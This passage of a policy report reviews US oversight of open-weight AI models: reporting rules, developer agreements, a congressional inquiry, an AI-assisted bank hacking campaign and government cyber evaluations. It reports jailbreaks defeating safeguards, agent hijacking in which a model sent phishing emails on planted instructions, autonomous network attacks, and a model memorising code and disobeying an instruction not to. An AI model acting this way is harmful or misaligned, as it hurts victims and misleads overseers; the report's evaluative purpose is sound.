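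A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The bureau would therefore have learned from the second trigger which companies could train such a model, even if they had not started.

After receiving a notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions and given it 30 days to answer. It wanted to know what the company was training or planned to train, how it secured that work, who owned and held the weights, and how the weights were protected. It also wanted the results of red-team tests for dangerous capabilities.

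The reporting requirement would have been useful for open-weight models because a company planning to publish a very large model would have had to report the training run in advance, while it could still reconsider the release. But the threshold was too high for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open-weight models of the time, to trigger a report by itself. Meta published the model a week before NTIA's report came out and said training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold.

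The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting requirement ended with the order. The bureau had run a pilot survey of developers earlier in 2024, so the government received some of this information, but the quarterly reports never began.

### Voluntary agreements with five companies

The Trump administration has relied on agreements with developers instead. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to match the priorities of the AI Action Plan, Tom's Hardware reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

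The agreements are better than the proposed rule in one way, because CAISI's staff can run the model themselves and try things the company did not think of or preferred not to try. Under the rule, the bureau would have read companies' reports on their own tests. But the agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and a company can leave. The renegotiation also shows that the terms can change with the administration. According to Tom's Hardware, the press reported a day before the announcement that the White House was considering a compulsory review before release, but the review framework Trump set up by executive order the following month is voluntary.

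The agreements fit closed models better than open-weight ones. Four of the five companies have published the weights of some of their models, including Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi), OpenAI (gpt-oss) and xAI (earlier versions of Grok). The reported terms refer to unreleased models in general, which is broad enough to include open-weight models, but they do not establish that the companies must submit them. The figure of 40 evaluations does not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

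Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, names Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab as American publishers of open-weight models, but none of them was among the five companies in the May announcement. Nor was the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes training data and code along with its weights. CAISI can download their models like anyone else, but only after release. The companies that most needed a test before release therefore had no reported agreement. This may partly reflect where the administration thought the danger lay, because the most capable American models were closed.

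### Auditors and state filings

Meta and Nvidia did join a later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The other four companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described the Accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to deal with the subject. Just before a company publishes a model's weights, an auditor could usefully check whether the company had carried out the tests its own procedures require. But the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could drop its auditor or keep the findings from the government without breaking any law.

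Some states do compel disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold as the federal order, 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. The largest companies must also publish their safety procedures and send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state from 1 January 2027. These laws give state officials some of the information the Commerce Department wanted. But developers can report only the incidents they learn about, and they may learn of few that involve open-weight models.

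### How developers test the models they publish

A company can disclose only the tests that someone has run. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, reviews how evaluators tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. (A family is a group of related models, often the same design in several sizes.) The paper argues that evaluators designed most existing methods for closed models, and that these methods fail to account for risks specific to open weights. It proposes a set of approaches proportionate to those risks and checks the 37 families against four of them. One family met all four, and most met none.

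The developers of the other 36 may have run many ordinary safety tests without meeting any of the four. But ordinary tests can be misleading for an open-weight model. If a company tests a chatbot along with the filters that screen users' questions, the results apply to people who use it through the company's website, but not to someone who downloads the weights.

If the government required every publisher of open weights to report its test results now, it would mostly receive results that Paskov and colleagues consider inadequate. It would first need to decide which tests count. NIST began to do this in its draft guidance on misuse.

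### What three companies told Congress

None of these channels was designed to show how people use open-weight models once they have them. Some of the best public evidence on that came from Congress. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to ask which models the companies used, how they had chosen them and what contact they had with the Chinese suppliers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). They also wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash.

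The committees published their findings on 20 November. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee describe seven months of work with company documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and classified briefings. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the inquiry went beyond the three companies to cover the origin and training of the models, and whether the United States had an adequate open-weight strategy of its own.

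Airbnb used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its customer service agent. DoorDash sent some tasks in an internal system to Kimi, made by Moonshot AI of Beijing. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists three companies' uses of Chinese models as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, which are all routine business tasks.

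The companies gave similar reasons. According to Uren, they compared models on performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility, and found the Chinese ones competitive on all four. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid connection. Suppliers bill for text by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The ratio applies only to hosted models, because the committees did not calculate the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own computers. Airbnb also valued being able to change the model, and told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility."

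Anysphere's case shows why use is hard to trace. In March 2026 the company released Composer 2, a coding model, and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi. Until then, a programmer using Composer 2 could have told a government survey in good faith that no Chinese model was involved. The chairmen write in their foreword that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from.

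Anysphere has since told the committees that it may move away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Anysphere also has a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX, which bought it earlier in 2026, develops its own Grok models.

DoorDash said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It accepts only secure file formats and checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If anyone has altered a file since the developer published it, its code will not match the original's. This check can detect a tampered copy, but not something the original developer hid in the model.

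This is better evidence of use than anything the executive branch had made public from companies. Committee staff saw internal records and could question the people who chose the models. But Airbnb and Anysphere had acknowledged using Chinese models before the letters went out, so the committees learned more about known users and did not find hidden ones. Three technology companies are also a small and unrepresentative sample, and Congress collected the information once, while a monitoring program would have to collect it repeatedly.

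The committees' evidence of harm to the companies is weaker. One of their five findings is that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Uren, who agrees with much of the report, calls its treatment of the specific risks "a bit handwavy" and rightly points out that any AI system, including an American one, could have hard-to-detect flaws. The warning is also of little use for setting a threshold, because nobody knows how to take the measurement officials would need.

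### What the usage figures leave out

The committees' main number for the whole market comes from OpenRouter, an American company that routes customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens requested from the United States through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. AI Central's *The Undercut*, a newsletter article that draws on CNBC reporting, covers a longer period for Chinese models alone. They handled more than 30 percent of business tokens on OpenRouter every week from early February 2026 and reached 46 percent in June, up from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The committees' figure counts open-weight models from any country, while the newsletter's counts only Chinese models, but both indicate rapid growth.

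The committees warn that data of this kind could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. If a company downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, its staff may send the model millions of requests a day, but none of them passes through OpenRouter, there is no bill to count, and Alibaba does not see them. Download counts would not measure this use either, because one download might serve a student for an afternoon or a bank for years, and people can copy the files without downloading them again.

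The data are also biased in the other direction, which the warning does not mention. Companies use OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, often to save money, so its customers are probably more likely than others to choose a cheap open-weight model. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic usually does not appear in the data. The 60 percent is therefore a share of traffic on one platform, and nobody can convert it into a share of the American market without knowing how much use of open-weight and closed models goes uncounted.

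More than a year after the Action Plan told CAISI to assess the adoption of foreign models, congressional investigators were still citing a private company's traffic data.

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to state on their websites if they use Chinese models, which would provide better information about use. Three people described the idea to Reuters, whose report NDTV published as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed it, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. The idea was meant to discourage companies from relying on Chinese technology without restricting it.

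Such a rule would cover companies that run models on their own servers, whose use does not appear in traffic data. It would miss American and European open-weight models, and also companies that do not know which models are in the software they buy, as Cursor's customers did not at first. The House committees recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would give these buyers that information. Neither measure would reveal use by criminals, who would not disclose it.

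### The South Korean bank breaches

The House chairmen cite cyberattacks in South Korea as evidence that open-weight models already cause serious harm. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's banks and other financial companies. Citing public reports, the chairmen attribute the attacks to a person using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Independent reporting supports much of this account, but the role of open weights remains uncertain.

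Its developers made the tool, ARTEX, for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX scans a target for flaws and works out possible routes of attack with little human help. It needs a language model to do this. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek.

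At first it was unclear how much AI had contributed. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported in early October that an official thought it highly likely that the attacker had used ARTEX, but that authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, saw the attacks' speed as evidence of AI's role. He told the Korea Times that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on that scale, but these had taken days. He also cautioned that the use of a Chinese-language tool was not enough reason to blame China, since anyone can download and modify such software.

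The American security company CrowdStrike then published more direct evidence, finding that ARTEX had run mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker had also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). It found inconsistent personal details for a résumé in one session but could not verify them, and the attacker remained unidentified.

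DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, so the chairmen have a real case to cite. But Grok 4.6 and the Claude model that normally runs in Claude Code are closed. The attacker also probably did not run the DeepSeek model on a private computer. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, the researchers thought the attacker likely reached it through a proxy or reseller, a service that passes requests to a model running elsewhere.

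This matters for marginal risk because a hosting company can screen requests and cut off a customer, much as the developer of a closed model can. An attack through a hosted service therefore does not depend on the attacker having the weights. Publishing the weights could still have made a difference, because it allows many companies to host a model, including some that do no screening. The breaches alone do not show whether it did. Someone would have to run ARTEX with several closed models against similar systems and see whether the models' safeguards stopped it. If they did, the case for added risk from open weights would be much stronger.

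By 14 October, 16 financial companies had reported incidents that exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to The Korea Times' *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Early counts were too low. KB Kookmin Bank first reported 119 affected customers, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* later put the number at 2,210, with 25,729 at Shinhan Bank and 43,246 at Yegaram Savings Bank. The brokerage Daishin Securities lost data on another 38,490 customers in an attack it detected on 17 October. The same person may not have been behind the later attacks, so they should not all count as evidence about ARTEX or DeepSeek.

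In an emergency security check, most Korean financial companies rated their own defenses adequate. Two weeks after regulators published the results, Daishin, the asset manager Mirae and the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb disclosed their breaches. An American program that relied on developers' accounts of their own safeguards could have the same problem.

CrowdStrike's evidence came from directories that the attacker had mistakenly left open on the Internet, which held session histories, ARTEX settings and files that Claude Code had saved. Without those files, investigators would have had much less evidence of which models the attacker had used. An attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private computer and secured the files would have left no record of its use with DeepSeek, a hosting company or OpenRouter.

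## What government tests of open-weight models found

Officials can also test an open-weight model without help from its developer or users. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six evaluations of such models, one of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The evaluations cover eight models from three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai).

Moonshot and Z.ai announced their latest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights. For these two models, the table gives the date the weights were due.

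| Model | Weights public | Results published | Subjects tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, safeguards, agent hijacking, censorship, cost | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship | Best Chinese model at its release |
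| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | About as capable as GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, agent hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards | Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber | Completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts |
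| GLM-5.3 | Due about 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Cyber | Best open-weight model at cyber tasks so far |

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised American developers in January 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and published the results on 30 September in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), about six weeks after DeepSeek released V3.1, the newest of the three. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's paid service, so the results apply to the models anyone can download.

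The American models were ahead in almost every area, most of all in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 74 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40 percent. The safeguards differed even more. When CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

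CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools such as an email account, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. In a simulated office, DeepSeek's V3.1 followed such instructions to send phishing emails in 48 percent of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. This is a risk to companies that give the model access to their email, whereas NTIA had been more concerned about people using models to harm others.

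Much of the evaluation was this kind of advice to buyers. CAISI measured how often each model repeated Chinese Communist Party positions, and it compared costs. It found GPT-5-mini 35 percent cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Cybernews objected that this compared a very large model with a relatively small one. CAISI had picked GPT-5-mini because of the similar performance. That is a fair basis for a buyer's choice, but not for a claim that American models are cheaper in general. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the report as proof that "American AI dominates."

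CAISI followed the Action Plan's instruction to look at adoption. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen roughly 1,000 percent since January, and that V3.1 had received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter in its first four weeks. These are public counts, with the same gaps as the traffic data that congressional investigators used a year later.

CAISI's next evaluation, which was shorter, covered Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot released the model on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 12 December. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models solved 40 percent of Cybench. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly cataloged software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent and V3.1 scored 36.7 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 each scored about 66 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking's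 answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, compared with 7 percent for its answers in English. CAISI published no results on the model's safeguards.

### A common scale for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results into one number using a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who have taken exams of differing difficulty.

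The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It gives model *i* an ability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model therefore succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

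In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro roughly matched the leading American models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. Those models were about two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so it was hard for any developer to train for those two.

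A single overall score is convenient for tracking progress but less useful for spotting danger. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so cyber ability made up only a fifth of the score, and a model could be mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into computers. V4 Pro's cyber result came from one benchmark of 285 hacking puzzles. Using a subset of the puzzles, CAISI estimated the model's score at 32 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. The evaluation included the cost of running the model but did not test its safeguards.

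### GLM-5.2 and the limits of refusal

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), is much more detailed than the two before it and has a separate scale for cyber ability.

One of its two main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write code that exploits the flaw as fully as it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

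GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available credit, compared with 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Across all the cyber tests, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. UK AISI reached the same result with 70 cyber tasks of its own, which makes this one of the better-supported results in the series.

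CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, in a compressed format that Z.ai appeared to use for customers. To check that compression or a wrong setting had not weakened the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require much the same skills but don't state a criminal purpose. Its safeguards seem to respond more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work involved, and a criminal has no reason to state his purpose. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, which CAISI did not do, so a determined user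 could obtain at least as much help as CAISI did.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test therefore cannot show that the answers would bring anyone closer to building a weapon.

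In the cyber comparison, CAISI measured the American models' full ability by testing versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. GLM-5.2's low score relative to Mythos Preview therefore suggests that American developers lead in technology, but it is much weaker evidence about what an attacker can use. To judge marginal risk, it is better to compare GLM-5.2 with the American models as their developers offer them. CAISI made that comparison only in its tests of safeguards and hijacking, where it left the American companies' protections on.

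### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were due

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. It was the only one of the six evaluations published while the developer could still have kept the weights private.

The institutes worked quickly by running fewer tests. They ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They published no results on biology or ordinary software work.

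Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24.4 percent but far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. (GLM-5.2's score was three points higher than in CAISI's own report of the same month, so small differences on these tests mean little.) The gap was widest at the last and most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached that stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20.

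The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to do the rest by itself, using at most 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

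Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This is the most important result, and the average hides it. Four closed models that were already publicly available had done so before it, the two best in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten can be enough for a criminal with a list of potential victims, at least if nobody notices the failures, though it is poor for a business that wants a dependable tool.

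The Last Ones has no defenders or security software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas someone might notice an attack on a real network. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Many organizations still have systems like these. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

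The assessment contains no advice on whether Moonshot should publish the weights and mentions no discussion with the company. Moonshot did publish them, and by the autumn Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* counted Kimi K3 among the popular open-weight models. The U.S. government could hardly have ordered a Beijing company to withhold them. The test could still give notice to defenders, who had four days between the assessment's publication and the planned release.

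Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's output would see few good examples of hacking. This explanation is speculative and rests on an unproven accusation. If it is right, the safeguards on closed models restrain their own users and also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models, although a developer can get around that by teaching the skills directly.

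### GLM-5.3 and a missed chance to test early

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find software flaws by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, it gave access only to selected security partners.

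GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement came from further training, not size. A rule based on size alone would have treated the two models the same way.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the two-week delay was due to end. The developer had announced the delay publicly, which gave the government a better opportunity than it had with Kimi K3, but no government result appeared in time. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American models. It used four benchmarks. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4 percent of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4 percent on ExploitGym and 7.7 percent on OSS-Fuzz, according to ilSoftware.it's *Anthropic*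 (2026). The ranking is more useful than these percentages, which are hard to interpret without other models' scores on the same tasks.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Because the weights are public, others could check the results. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. It had also restricted Mythos Preview, arguing that such abilities were dangerous in the wrong hands, and a finding that a free Chinese model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards supports that argument.

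In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. These rates, 12 and 14 percent, are not directly comparable to the 57.2 percent that CAISI gave Mythos Preview on the same benchmark in July, because CAISI gives credit for partial progress and Anthropic counted only finished exploits. Z.ai used a third method, described in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). For each flaw, it pools everything the model achieved across three versions of the task, which tends to raise the score.

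Anthropic also used a harder test of its own, in which a model has to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed them all. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned published information about two known flaws into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. These demonstrations show what specialists can do with the models, though specialists could often do much of it before. Anthropic did not test whether beginners could use the models to do the same.

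Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests and never defeated Claude's. The GLM-5.3 result is consistent with what CAISI found for GLM-5.2. The Claude result needs more caution because Anthropic was testing its own model and could have prepared it for attacks its staff knew about.

Irregular, an AI security-testing company outside the two rivals, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec's (2026) *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. It moved between machines, controlled remote desktops and repaired its own tools when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios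 in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed all 12 scenarios in another Irregular evaluation.

Irregular then examined how GLM-5.3 got its answers. In one set of tests, the company had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had recalled the original code, which made the planted flaw easier to spot. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models also rely on memory, so this complicates scores and comparisons for both open and closed models.

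This casts some doubt on any benchmark built from public software, because a high score may partly reflect what a model has read. But memory alone does not explain GLM-5.3's results. The flaw in Anthropic's browser session was previously unknown, so the model could not have remembered it, and recalling source code would not be enough to complete an attack on Irregular's simulated networks. Anthropic, Irregular and CAISI disagree about how close GLM-5.3 comes to the best closed models, partly because they chose different closed models for comparison. They agree that it is better at attacks than any earlier open-weight model they had tested.

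Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Which models and risks the tests cover

All eight models that CAISI evaluated are Chinese, in line with the Action Plan's instruction to assess adversaries' systems. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only American open-weight model with published scores, and CAISI used it for comparison in the 2025 evaluations but did not evaluate it separately.

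Those scores suggest that gpt-oss, an American model, deserved an evaluation of its own. In the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss did worse than the Chinese model on seven of eight benchmarks. But on Cybench, one of the two cyber benchmarks, it scored 49.5 percent, the highest of any open-weight model in the table, including the DeepSeek models, and higher than the closed Opus 4. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had a month after its own release. CAISI published nothing about how well the safeguards of the two models compared.

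Some of CAISI's unpublished evaluations may cover American open-weight models. But a company choosing between a Chinese model and an American one can read about the Chinese model's weaknesses in a government report and will find no comparable report on the American model.

Three companies are also a narrow sample of Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb used for customer service, has no evaluation of its own in the series, though CAISI included one Qwen model in a chart on censorship. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which CrowdStrike linked to the attacks on South Korean banks, has no evaluation of its own either. Tom's Hardware reports that V4.1-Flash scored 0 percent in Anthropic's exploit tests. If CrowdStrike is right, a model that fails to write any advanced browser exploits can still help someone steal bank customers' data. Criminals may choose a model because it is cheap and easy to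 get, so testing only the most capable models will miss some of those they use.

The evaluations have also come to cover fewer subjects. Since December 2025, only the evaluation of GLM-5.2 has included a test on dangerous biology, and that test measured the model's willingness to answer. CAISI also used general science exams that contain some biology, but a model can pass those without being able to guide anyone through laboratory work. None of the five later evaluations covers help with chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Some of this work is classified, and publishing a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could be dangerous, so the public record does not show how much the government knows about these risks. The record also contains no test of image generators, the source of the sexual abuse imagery that concerned NTIA.

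Cyberattacks get most of the attention partly because they are easy to test. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, and nobody gets hurt in a simulated network. Evaluators would need volunteers, a laboratory and months of time to find out whether a model helps a hobbyist make a weapon, as in NTIA's worked example. CAISI's published evaluations all test models working alone, so none of them measures how much a model helps a person with a given level of training.

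The evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no rule for choosing a model and no date for the next test. In practice, CAISI has picked whichever Chinese model looked strongest at the time. The intervals between publications range from six days to 20 weeks. CAISI has also changed its cyber benchmarks, from Cybench in 2025 to ExploitBench and others in 2026, as the older ones became too easy for the models. Its statistical scale is meant to make old and new results comparable, but that works only if enough models take both sets of tests.

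The delays have become shorter. CAISI published its results about six weeks after the release of DeepSeek V3.1, five weeks after Kimi K2 Thinking and a month after GLM-5.2. It published results for Kimi K3 a week after launch, by running fewer tests with a partner. This was possible because Moonshot opened its service to customers before it published the weights. When a developer releases both on the same day, CAISI cannot test the model before the weights are public unless the developer has agreed to give it early access.

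## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2024 NTIA had only commenters' guesses about the policymaking runway, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. By the end of 2026 several groups, including CAISI, had published estimates based on tests, and most of their figures for recent models fell between two and eight months. That range is still wide for officials making decisions, but much of the variation has identifiable causes.

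### Turning scores into months

Evaluators measure the lag by scoring open and closed models on a common scale. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anyone planning for the next release needs the 64-day figure, because it measures how long an open-weight developer took to catch up. The 93-day figure measures how long ago a closed model reached the level of the best open-weight model.

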